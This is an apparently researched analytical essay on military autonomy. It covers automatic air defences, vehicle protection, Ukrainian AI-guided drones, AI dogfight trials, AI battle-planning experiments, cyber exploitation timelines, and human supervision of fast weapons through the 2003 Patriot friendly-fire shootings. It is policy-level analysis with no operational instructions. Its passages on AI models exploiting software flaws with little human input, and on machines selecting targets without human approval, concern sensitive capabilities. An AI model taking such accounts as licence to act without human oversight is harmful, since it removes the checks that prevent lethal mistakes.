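The US military also uses a land version of Phalanx against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. Larger systems defend whole towns or bases. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and whether that place is worth defending with an interceptor. Britain's Rapier needed six seconds from detecting an aircraft to launching a missile. The American Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Commanders using Patriot or Iron Dome choose between approving each launch and supervising an automatic mode, depending on how close and how serious the threat is.

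Such weapons are common, though estimates of how many countries have them vary widely. SIPRI found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries in 2017, and 63 of them had more than one type. Scharre (2018) wrote that more than 30 nations had defensive weapons that people supervise but that can attack by themselves. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have had them since the early 1980s. The gap probably comes from differing definitions, since SIPRI's map includes "semi-automatic" systems.

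### Tanks that shoot down rockets

Active protection systems do the same for armoured vehicles. A sensor detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile, and a launcher on the vehicle fires at it before it hits. These systems have far less time to respond than those at sea. A rocket fired from 60 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in a fifth of a second, roughly the time a person needs to react to a flash of light.

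SIPRI cites an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one launched from about ten metres away. All 17 models in the survey carry out the whole sequence by themselves, because nobody could approve or even supervise a single interception in that time. The crew can switch the system off but has no part in the interception itself.

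The oldest of these models dates from 1978. By 2017, ten countries had vehicles with such systems, though only Israel and Russia had clearly used them in combat. Israel put its Trophy system on Merkava tanks in the 2014 Gaza war and reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006. The two wars were against different enemies, so Trophy may not explain the whole difference. The United States had pioneered the technology but still had not fielded it, partly because an explosion beside a tank can kill the infantry or civilians standing nearby.

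### Munitions that find their own way

Weapons that steer themselves are older than any of these defences. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, begins his history of them with Fido, an American torpedo that entered combat in May 1943. An aircraft dropped it near a German submarine, and it homed in on the submarine's sound. Heat-seeking air-to-air missiles followed in 1958.

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) distinguishes homing munitions from autonomous weapons by when the target is chosen. With a homing munition, a person chooses the target and then activates the weapon. With an autonomous weapon, a person activates the weapon before its target is chosen.

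Some weapons come close to being autonomous. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small charges, each of which uses its own sensors to find an armoured vehicle. A person chooses which column of tanks to attack, and the sensors determine which tanks are hit. The Pentagon classifies this as semi-autonomous. Horowitz gave the example of a missile that homes in on radar signals. The pilot launches it because he believes there is an enemy radar ahead, and after that nobody controls it, even if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school.

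Israel's Harpy is an autonomous weapon. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over a wide area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar without human approval. Scharre wrote in 2018 that five countries had bought it and that China had reportedly copied it. The American CAPTOR mine, which the Navy fielded in 1979, was also an autonomous weapon. It sat on the deep seabed, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at any it classified as hostile.

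Human reaction time explains little of this. Fido had to steer itself because the submarine kept moving and no airman could guide a torpedo under water. CAPTOR might have waited for months, which would have given an officer plenty of time to think, but there was no practical way to ask him.

### Why armed forces accepted these weapons

Four conditions recur in the cases above: there was little warning, the targets were mostly objects, the weapon defended or searched a small area, and a person had decided to switch it on. The weapons that armed forces rejected or bought only in small numbers suggest how much each condition mattered.

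The size of the search area seems to have mattered a great deal. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could travel 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, leaders feared that it would hit the wrong target, and that the danger would grow with a larger area or a longer search. A radio link to a supervisor would have helped, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

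The type of target also mattered. SIPRI found only three models of robotic sentry gun, from Israel and South Korea, that could detect people and potentially fire at them automatically, compared with dozens of air defence systems. Scharre wrote that South Korea had put one of these guns in the demilitarised zone on its northern border, but SIPRI reported that the 1953 armistice bans such weapons there and that nobody had ever fielded them in the zone.

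The CAPTOR mine, laid in the deep ocean, met three of the conditions even though time was not short. It did not target surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. So militaries have accepted autonomous weapons when little could go wrong, as well as when humans had no time to decide.

Human approval didn't guarantee safety either. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and sending civilian signals. Scharre argues that an automatic system with well-written rules would not have fired. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy has never required a human in the loop.

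### Ukraine: what the drone does and what the pilot does

Most of the attack drones in Ukraine are "first-person view" drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. In the autumn of 2026, a reporter watched a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, test a more automatic version in a field outside Kyiv (NPR, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026). The pilot flew the drone by hand and selected a target, an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

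The company calls this "terminal guidance" and says it covers the last 500 metres, which a small drone flying at 25 metres a second crosses in 20 seconds. In that time, a neural network trained on combat footage keeps the target in view and corrects the course, but the pilot has already decided what to attack. By Work's definition the drone is a homing munition, closer to a heat-seeking missile than to Harpy. The test used a single car on an open road, so it reveals little about how the drone would perform against camouflaged vehicles under fire.

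Jamming is the main reason for building such drones. Horowitz described Ukrainian weapons that continue to the target if the link fails in the last kilometre. *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, also gives electronic warfare as one of the main reasons.

Ukrainian units also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a long fibre-optic cable. These make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). This is strong evidence that the units want to overcome jamming rather than speed up human decisions, because a cable keeps the pilot in control until the explosion and does not help him think faster.

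The other reasons are danger and a shortage of soldiers. A 2026 essay on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week to attacks by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Many Ukrainian front-line units were at only 50 to 60% of full strength. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators off the battlefield. His near-term goal is to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy coming only later.

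Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reports that machines increasingly hold the Ukrainian front line. In the best-known example, from late 2025, armed ground robots held positions for 45 days while soldiers operated them remotely from safe locations and reloaded them every 48 hours. This was not the battlefield singularity, because soldiers still decided when to fire.

### How common autonomy is in Ukraine

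Scharre judged that people still flew most of the war's drones by remote control in 2025, and official figures add little to that. At the end of that year Ukrainian officials credited drones with more than 80% of the enemy targets destroyed, but the figure covers drones of every kind, so it can't be used to work out how many could guide themselves.

Autonomous guidance then spread during 2026, though nobody outside the Ukrainian armed forces can say exactly how far. NPR reports that dozens of military units use The Fourth Law's drone. The defence ministry claims that AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*, but the article gives no starting number, so the total is unclear. The ministry also described trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres and pick out a moving, lightly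 armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, which is harder than following a car that a pilot has already selected.

Drone makers' claims about speed deserve particular caution. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that enemy systems can decide in microseconds while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days". He sells these drones and offered no measurements, and his staff insist that people select the targets.

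### Drones that choose for themselves

Some drones in the war in Ukraine can probably select their own targets, but evidence that they have done so in combat is thin. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for targets and choose among them. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This doesn't show that the drones over Kyiv chose what to hit, because a drone can also use autonomous guidance to fly without satellite navigation to coordinates that an officer entered before take-off.

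Outsiders will struggle to settle such cases. Wreckage can reveal a camera and a powerful processor, and video can show the impact, but neither can establish whether a person picked the target shortly before.

An expert interviewed by UNN expects operators to stay for the short and medium term. He said the operator guides the drone to the right area before it starts searching by itself. He warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong and endanger friendly troops or civilians. A similar worry stopped LOCAAS, and his warning suggests that the old limits on area still make sense to people in the middle of a war.

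The clearest Ukrainian case of a machine taking over the decision to fire is Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to find and destroy Russian attack drones in the air without a person's approval for each one. The Cipher Brief essay argues that waiting for approvals in a mass raid could cause more deaths than it prevents. The argument is sound if the raid is big enough, because there would be too many drones to approve one by one. An attack drone flying at 50 metres a second, detected 20 kilometres away, gives the defenders nearly seven minutes. An officer who needs ten seconds per approval could deal with 40 drones in that time, but would fall far behind if 300 arrived together.

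The number of targets also strains the people who work with targeting software. Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras, which is more than 70 an hour, day and night. People still check the targets and assign the weapons, as they officially do with similar software in Gaza and Iran. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that definitions that cover only the weapon leave out the software where the lethal decision really happens. The warning is fair, though identifying a possible target is not the same as attacking it.

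### Dogfights against software

Air combat has produced the most direct contests between a machine and a pilot. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight finals in August 2020, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another at close range, using only guns. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced US Air Force pilot, who flew in a virtual-reality headset, five fights to none.

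The rules helped the software. The simulator gave it the exact position of the other aircraft, which real sensors can't do reliably. The software also won by firing head-on at very close range, which Air Force pilots may not do in training because of the risk of collision. The result showed that software could out-fly a good pilot when it had perfect information and a collision had no real consequences.

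DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that software can fly. AI programs first controlled it in December 2022. In September 2023 the aircraft flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and ending with nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet. DARPA announced in 2024 that the safety pilots on board had not needed to take over during the dogfights, but it did not publish who won. The flight that impressed Kendall was in this aircraft.

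In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing ran three tests of combat beyond visual range, where aircraft use radar and long-range missiles. Helsing's software flew a Gripen E fighter, and the last test was against a real aircraft. A pilot sat in the cockpit, and the software signaled when he should fire. This account comes from the companies, which sell the aircraft and the software.

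In all these trials, the organisers decided in advance that the other aircraft was the enemy, and nobody fired a live weapon at it. The trials are good evidence that software can manoeuvre a fighter faster, and perhaps better, than a person. They did not test whether software can tell a hostile aircraft from an airliner, which the crew of the *Vincennes* failed to do.

### Where speed is the cause

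One way to test whether lack of time took decisions away from the officer is to imagine giving him ten more minutes for each one. Lack of time was the cause if he would then take the decisions back, but not if he still couldn't make them or had never given them up.

| Case | Who selects the target? | Would more time bring back approval of each shot? | Main reason for the automation |
|---|---|---|---|
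| Vehicle protection | Machine | Yes | Reaction time |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Machine | Yes | Reaction time |
| Aegis in Auto-Special | Machine, under the captain's rules | Yes | Too many threats at once |
| Octopus interceptor | Machine, by design | Yes, and so would more operators | Too many threats at once |
| CAPTOR mine | Machine | No | No practical contact with a person |
| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | Pilot | The pilot already decides | Jamming |
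| Ukrainian ground robots | Operator | The operator already decides | Danger and too few soldiers |

Speed forced the person out completely only where the whole engagement lasts a few seconds or less. The pressure is milder for Aegis and Octopus, where a person could handle any one threat but not all of them. The systems in both groups all defend against incoming threats. The offensive weapons in the table gained autonomy for other reasons, and the drones that have most changed the war in Ukraine still depend largely on a pilot to choose their targets.

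## Is human thinking time really what slows combat down?

Human thinking time limits combat only when a person needs longer to decide than events allow. Suppose a howitzer will drive off ten minutes after a surveillance drone films it, and an attack drone needs six minutes to reach it. That leaves four minutes for the video to reach an officer and for him to approve the attack, and he needs one minute to decide. If the video arrives at once, he approves the attack in time, and a machine that decides in a second would do no better. If the video takes five minutes, even an instant decision would be too late. A faster decision would help only if the video takes between three and four minutes, which leaves the officer less than the minute he needs.

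If the chance to act lasts for a time *T*, and everything except the decision takes *D*, a person can still make the decision if he needs less than *T* − *D*. Better radios and faster drones shorten *D*, which gives him more time to think. He has less time when a faster enemy shortens *T*, or when many targets appear at once and he has to divide *T* among them.

"Thinking" also covers two tasks, preparing options and choosing between them. Armed forces have published much more about how AI speeds up preparing options than about how it speeds up choosing.

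### Timing battle planners against software

The most detailed public figures come from the US Air Force, which began a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas in 2025. Software teams get about two weeks to build tools for one small part of the job of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them tasks. The organisers then compare how battle managers and software perform in a simulated battle. Most of the published results come from Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for an Air Force command-and-control wing. She gives the number of software teams but not how many people the organisers timed.

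In the first round, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions were possible, allowed and desirable for each object in the scenario, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. They first worked without help and then faced similar scenarios with tools from five teams. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the average decision time fell to a seventh, and that the software produced three times as many valid answers with about the same error rate as people. Practice may explain part of the gain, since everyone worked unaided first, but a person was still involved in the faster decisions.

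In the second round, the task was to choose the best available weapon for each target. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was therefore about 400 times as fast per plan. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that not all the machine plans were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to pick the right kind of sensor for the weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. It also mentions a case where 70% of the recommendations were valid and one change to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90%.

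Subtle mistakes matter because someone has to spend time finding them. Suppose an officer needs a minute to check each plan. If he checks all ten, the job takes about ten minutes instead of 16, and most of the 400-fold speed advantage disappears. If he stops at the first plan that works, and 70% of them do, he needs about a minute and a half on average, so the whole job is still about ten times as fast as it was at 16 minutes. With more plans, checking them all soon becomes impossible. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour for about 20 problems, and at a minute each, 6,000 solutions would take 100 hours to check.

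In the third round, in September 2025, British, Canadian and American personnel had to plan complete operations that combined different services, such as protecting a disabled navy ship or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable.

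That comparison is between the best AI tool and people in general, and Henley gives no figures for the other tools. The conditions also put the people at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken the human participants outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified data instead of the real performance figures they knew. Both sides received about 20 pages of instructions and statistics, which people under time pressure forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reorganised the spreadsheets and converted the written material into a form its software could use, and the one-minute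 figure presumably excludes that work.

The 97% is still strong evidence that software can produce workable plans from a large body of clean, unfamiliar information much faster than tired people can, but it is weaker evidence about war, where information is rarely clean. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so staff had to announce airfield closures and delays by hand. According to Ohlund, none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that a force can carry out.

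A larger experiment, MASH, followed in May 2026 and joined three of these functions into one process. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026), an Air Force captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking the week before, and could complete five or six with the software. The team had also had a week of practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the data were still being analyzed, and he did not say what share of the plans were usable. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) reports another DASH round in July but gives no figures for speed or quality.

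These results support the claim that people are slow at preparing plans. They give little support for removing the person who chooses a plan, because no round compared an officer who approves each attack with a machine that attacks by itself. The flight can also take much longer than the planning. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs an hour to reach a target 900 kilometres away. Cutting the planning from 19 minutes to one reduces the total from 79 minutes to 61, which makes the strike 1.3 times as fast.

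Some of the human delay comes from waiting for authorization rather than from thinking. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a cyber or space operation and can only prepare options for a general who does. If the general is asleep or on another call, a faster planning tool produces the options sooner, but they still have to wait for approval. Giving a junior commander the authority in advance would save that time without any AI.

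### How fast cyber attackers move

The Cipher Brief essay that argues for machine-speed decisions relies most heavily on cyber defence, where its main evidence is the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers. A newly found security flaw in a program usually receives a public number, called a CVE. Attackers then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The tracker measures the time between the publication of the CVE and the first confirmed attack.

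Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* reports that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 771 days for flaws numbered in 2018 to 68 days for 2021, half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025. A median of zero means that attackers exploited at least half of the 2025 flaws on or before the day of publication. The sample's 3,515 flaws are all known to have been used in attacks and make up only about 1.5% of published flaws.

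The Cipher Brief reported in May 2026 that the mean had fallen below one day that year and would reach one minute by 2028. The guide's own table, from an audit the same month, gives a 2026 mean of 2.4 days, based on only 44 cases. The forecast extends a curve fitted to the yearly figures, so any error in those figures carries over into it.

The early figures are probably too high. The US government's list of exploited flaws started only in November 2021, and the tracker uses the date a flaw joined that list as the date of attack. A flaw that attackers used within a week of its disclosure in November 2018, but that the government listed three years later, could count as a three-year gap. The tracker's compilers use a second database to find earlier dates for these years, but it can't catch every case. In the critique *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026), a specialist who works on a commercial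 database of flaws, concludes that the chart mainly shows skewed data. Jericho adds that a CVE can appear long after the flaw became public, so an ordinary attack can look like a "zero-day", an attack before disclosure. For 2024, the tracker shows 320 zero-days and Jericho's database shows 89. However, Jericho works for a competitor and concedes that the skew is nearly impossible to prove without the raw data.

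The recent figures are too low for a different reason. They can't yet include a flaw published in 2026 that attackers first use in 2029. Such omissions can push the average below zero. StackHawk (2026), a security vendor's blog, acknowledges the omissions but wrongly argues that they can only pull the average towards zero. Suppose attackers first use 40 of a year's flaws ten days before disclosure and another 60 two years after it. In the first year the tracker records only the 40, and their mean is minus ten days. Once attackers have used all 100, the mean is 434 days.

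Google's security researchers found a similar fall with different data. Their average fell from 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant. This series has weaknesses too. ProjectDiscovery, another vendor, notes that the well-known figure of five days for 2023 leaves out 15 extreme cases, and that including them raises the average to 47 days. Attackers have almost certainly become faster, but the data aren't reliable enough to predict exactly when people will become too slow.

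The averages are also weaker evidence about human approval than they seem. A negative figure means that the attack came before the disclosure, when defenders usually had no patch to approve, so removing the reviewer would not have helped them. Once a patch exists, the review is a tiny part of the delay. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws known to be under attack, up from 32 the year before, according to the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 data, reported by Tenable (2026) and IT Brew's *By the numbers*. An hour spent reviewing the patch would be about 0.1% of those 43 days. Tenable blames the growing number of flaws and a lack of time to deal with them. The bottleneck here is a shortage of security staff, and software that wrote and tested patches could help a great deal while a person still approved the result.

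Other cyber decisions do leave no time for human thought. Criminal groups often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another stealing or encrypting the data. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Nobody can read a warning, understand it and disconnect the computer in 22 seconds. Automatic disconnection is sensible, particularly because it is easy to reverse if the software picks the wrong laptop.

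However, that drop came from better preparation. The first group now installs the second group's software during the break-in. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused the breaches. Attackers remained in a network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, and for most victims that delay mattered far more than the minutes it took to decide what to do.

### What Boyd meant by a faster loop

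Supporters of the speed argument appeal to Boyd's authority, but they usually rely on a simplified version of his loop. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, contrasts the familiar four-step circle with the fuller diagram that Boyd presented in 1995. The most important step in the fuller version is orientation, in which a person uses his experience, his culture and new information to make sense of what he sees. Orientation affects what he looks for, which choices occur to him and how he acts, and the results change how he understands the next situation.

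When people misread a situation, a faster decision loop only makes them act on the mistake sooner. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data, and deciding twice as quickly would have given the airliner even less chance of surviving.

Johnson also quotes Boyd's warning that the fast rhythm of small units must fit within the slower rhythm of the levels above them, or the force loses its cohesion. Suppose an artillery battery can find and destroy a bridge in two minutes, but its division plans to cross that bridge the next morning. Making the battery faster only gives the division less time to call off the strike. Johnson sees more promise in "mission command", in which senior officers set the aim and trust junior ones to choose the means. This can speed up decisions because junior officers don't have to ask permission at every step.

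Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reach a related conclusion in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), which Johnson cites. They treat AI as a tool that makes prediction easier, where prediction means using available information to fill in missing information. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much. When prediction becomes easier, armies make more predictions, so they need more good data and more judgement. For example, software might estimate a 70% chance that a truck carries ammunition and a 30% chance that it carries a family. A better model could raise the first estimate to 90%, but someone would still have to decide how high it must be to justify an attack.

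On this view, automation works best where the data are good and people can spell out the judgement in advance. Missile defence meets both conditions because radar tracks the missile well and every captain wants to stop it. A commander who must choose between holding a town and saving his battalion has poor information about the enemy and no agreed rule for the choice.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, also looks beyond reaction time. It examines how AI could affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. The report describes its assessment as preliminary and suggests that the US military should use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, mission command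 and cyber resilience. Deception is a particular problem for the speed argument, because software that fires within a second at anything resembling a tank will just waste missiles on inflatable decoys sooner.

The sceptics' case is strong for command decisions but weaker for narrow defensive tasks, where orientation is simple and most of the work is done before the battle. For example, Boyd's theory is no reason to make an officer approve every shot against ten incoming missiles.

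### Could machines take over judgement too?

Johnson argues that machines cannot perform human judgement, and that people cope better with new situations because they can reason to the best explanation and think laterally. Evidence published in 2026 weakens that claim. In the third DASH round, people struggled with unfamiliar problems while the best software produced workable plans. Cyber research provides another example. The Cipher Brief cites Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model can find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input. The company also said its Claude models had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used software, many of which experts had missed for decades. Anthropic was describing its own products, but such discoveries are hard to dismiss as routine pattern-matching.

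The essay also claims that the machine errors human reviewers catch are becoming rarer, but it gives no error rate. If the claim is right, reviewers add less accuracy each year while causing the same delay, which strengthens the argument for removing them.

In each of these successes, people could check the answer. An exploit either breaks into the program or fails. DASH evaluators could judge whether a plan was viable because the organisers had supplied the commander's aims and the data on missiles and jammers. The results are therefore evidence about choosing how to achieve an aim, and much less about choosing which aim is worth pursuing. Johnson gives examples of the second kind of decision, such as when a state should seek peace instead of escalating. That decision has no known correct answer to check against, and there is no large set of comparable wars to learn it from.

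The Air Force has started to test messier problems. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that battle managers in the July 2026 round faced ambiguous situations with trade-offs and no perfect answer. Published results from such tests would be much better evidence about judgement than another record for plans per minute.

Even if a machine had excellent judgement, the officer would not always be a bottleneck. If he has four minutes to spare and uses one, his decision does not delay the engagement, and he might catch a mistake that the software's designers never thought of.

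### Where the person is the slowest step

The table compares six kinds of combat. Values marked "est." are rough estimates based on typical speeds and distances, and real cases vary widely.

| Kind of combat | Time available | Human decision | Other delays | Is the person the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence at sea | 50 to 83 s for a missile first seen at 15 to 25 km (est.) | 10 s per missile (est.) | Interceptor's flight, 10 to 30 s (est.) | In large raids, against very fast missiles and at close range |
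| Cyber defence | 22 s before the hand-over to a second group (Kutscher) | 10 min to 1 h to review a warning or patch (est.) | 43 days to patch (Tenable) | For disconnecting a computer, but rarely for patching |
| Air combat | 1 to 2 s in a close pass, 60 s for a missile fired from 60 km (est.) | 0.2 s to react, several seconds to choose (est.) | Turning the aircraft, about 10 s (est.) | For close manoeuvre, but unclear for permission to fire |
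| Drone attack on a vehicle | 10 to 30 min before it moves (est.) | 5 to 30 s to pick the target (est.) | Flight of 10 km, about 7 min (est.), and jamming | Rarely, for a single drone |
| Planned air strike | Several hours (est.) | 16 min (Breaking Defense) to 19 min (Henley) to prepare options | Flight of 900 km, 1 h, plus fuelling and arming (est.), and approval from other commands | Sometimes for preparing the options, rarely for choosing |
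| Campaign decision | Days to weeks (est.) | Hours to days (est.) | Shipping ammunition 10,000 km, about 11 days (est.) | Very rarely |

The time limit is clearest in missile defence. If a missile will hit a ship in 50 seconds and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, an officer has 30 seconds left, which is enough for a ten-second decision. If the missile flies three times as fast, it arrives in about 17 seconds, and the same interceptor would be too late even if the officer decided instantly. In a large raid, the officer also runs out of time to approve each shot, but can still order the defence of the whole ship.

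Close air combat is a second real case, although people have fought this way for more than a century. Two fighters 600 metres apart, each flying towards the other at 250 metres a second, pass in just over a second. Software that reacts in a few hundredths of a second has an advantage in flying the aircraft, but that doesn't show that it also needs to make the decision to kill. The AI dogfights did not test this, so they provide little evidence about how long a pilot needs to identify an unknown aircraft at long range, or how often that delay would be fatal.

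The pilot of a single attack drone decides in seconds, while the flight takes minutes. One pilot could not steer a hundred drones attacking together, but an officer could still choose the target for all of them, as artillery officers do for a hundred shells.

Planned strikes partly support the argument. People take a long time to prepare them, and software already seems able to do some of that work much faster. But most of the remaining delay comes from fuel, munitions, distance and permission. Decision speed matters even less at the level of a campaign. If a general spends a day deciding where to attack and the ammunition takes 11 days to arrive, a machine that decides in a second brings the attack forward by at most a day, and not at all if the ammunition ships before he decides.

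The evidence about China is particularly thin. Johnson cites a 2022 forecast in the PLA's official newspaper that AI would automate the OODA loop in commanding autonomous weapons and replace human observation and judgement, but his summary mentions no Chinese system that has beaten a human staff. To test a claim that one had, outsiders would need to know the task, who the human planners were and how many of the machine's plans would have worked. Only some of this information is available for DASH, which took place entirely in simulation.

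Timings from real combat would be more useful than either. A record of a few hundred strikes could show how many minutes of each one went to finding the target, passing on the data, waiting for permission, getting approval and flying. It could also show how many targets escaped while an officer was still thinking, which is the number the whole argument depends on.

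## Can a person control a system that acts faster than they can think?

A person who supervises a fast weapon can usually stop it, but it may attack several more times first. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, decide to intervene and get the command to the weapon, which keeps attacking in the meantime. So

attacks made before a stop takes effect = attack rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop).

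Suppose a weapon attacks once every two seconds, and its supervisor takes 12 seconds to notice a mistake, five to decide what to do and three to stop the weapon. The weapon attacks ten times in those 20 seconds. If it attacked only once every five minutes, the supervisor would probably stop it before it attacked again. A program that sent 50 harmful commands a second over a network would send 1,000 in the same 20 seconds.

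In this example, a better stop button that cut the last step from three seconds to one would prevent only one attack, while a clearer display that halved the time to notice would prevent three.

The formula counts all attacks, some of which may be correct. A veto works better against a repeated fault than against an isolated one. If the software mistakes every bus for a troop carrier, all ten attacks may be wrong, and stopping the weapon prevents many more. If it makes a single mistake, the harm is already done by the time the supervisor reacts, and stopping the weapon only prevents later attacks that would probably have been correct.

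It also works better with slow munitions. If each one flies for eight seconds and the crew can recall it in flight, six of the ten will have hit something by the time the stop takes effect, and the crew can still recall the other four. If the flight takes a minute, they can recall all ten.

All this assumes that the supervisor notices the mistake. If he doesn't, the weapon keeps firing until it runs out of targets or ammunition. In 2003 the US Army learned that supervisors can't always be relied on to notice.

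### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both cases. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and after the shootings he led the Army's efforts to make its operators more vigilant. He isn't a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about the danger in 1992 and it had ignored him. But he also reports the findings of the Army's board of inquiry, including a conclusion he rejects.

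In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's operators would have accepted almost any risk of error, since the alternative was a nuclear explosion. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

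When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for an operator to take part in each step, so crews switched the mode on. They reportedly had near misses with friendly aircraft but shot none down. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself", reduced the experience and training of its crews, and expected them to trust the system without question.

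In the first shooting in 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. To the crew, this looked like an attack on their own equipment, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Hawley thinks they did what the Army had trained them to do.

Commanders now wanted a second look before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This makeshift form of approval failed in the second shooting.

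That time, electromagnetic interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for the missile, found the F-18 instead and destroyed it. Hawley has never believed the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18.

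The director could still have stopped the attack, because an operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight. The board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to justify an abort and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. An interceptor that travels 20 kilometres at 1,000 metres a second, for example, arrives in 20 seconds. In that time the director would first have had to realise that the order had started an attack, since a supervisor who thinks nothing has been fired isn't looking for a reason to abort. The director would then have had to doubt that the object on the screen was a missile and have someone abort the shot.

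### Why training and trust failed

Major General Michael Vane, who then led the Army's air-defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could be alert when needed if its work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The board of inquiry criticised training that rewarded "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew that has practised only the standard case knows which button to press when a missile appears, but has not practised judging whether the missile is real.

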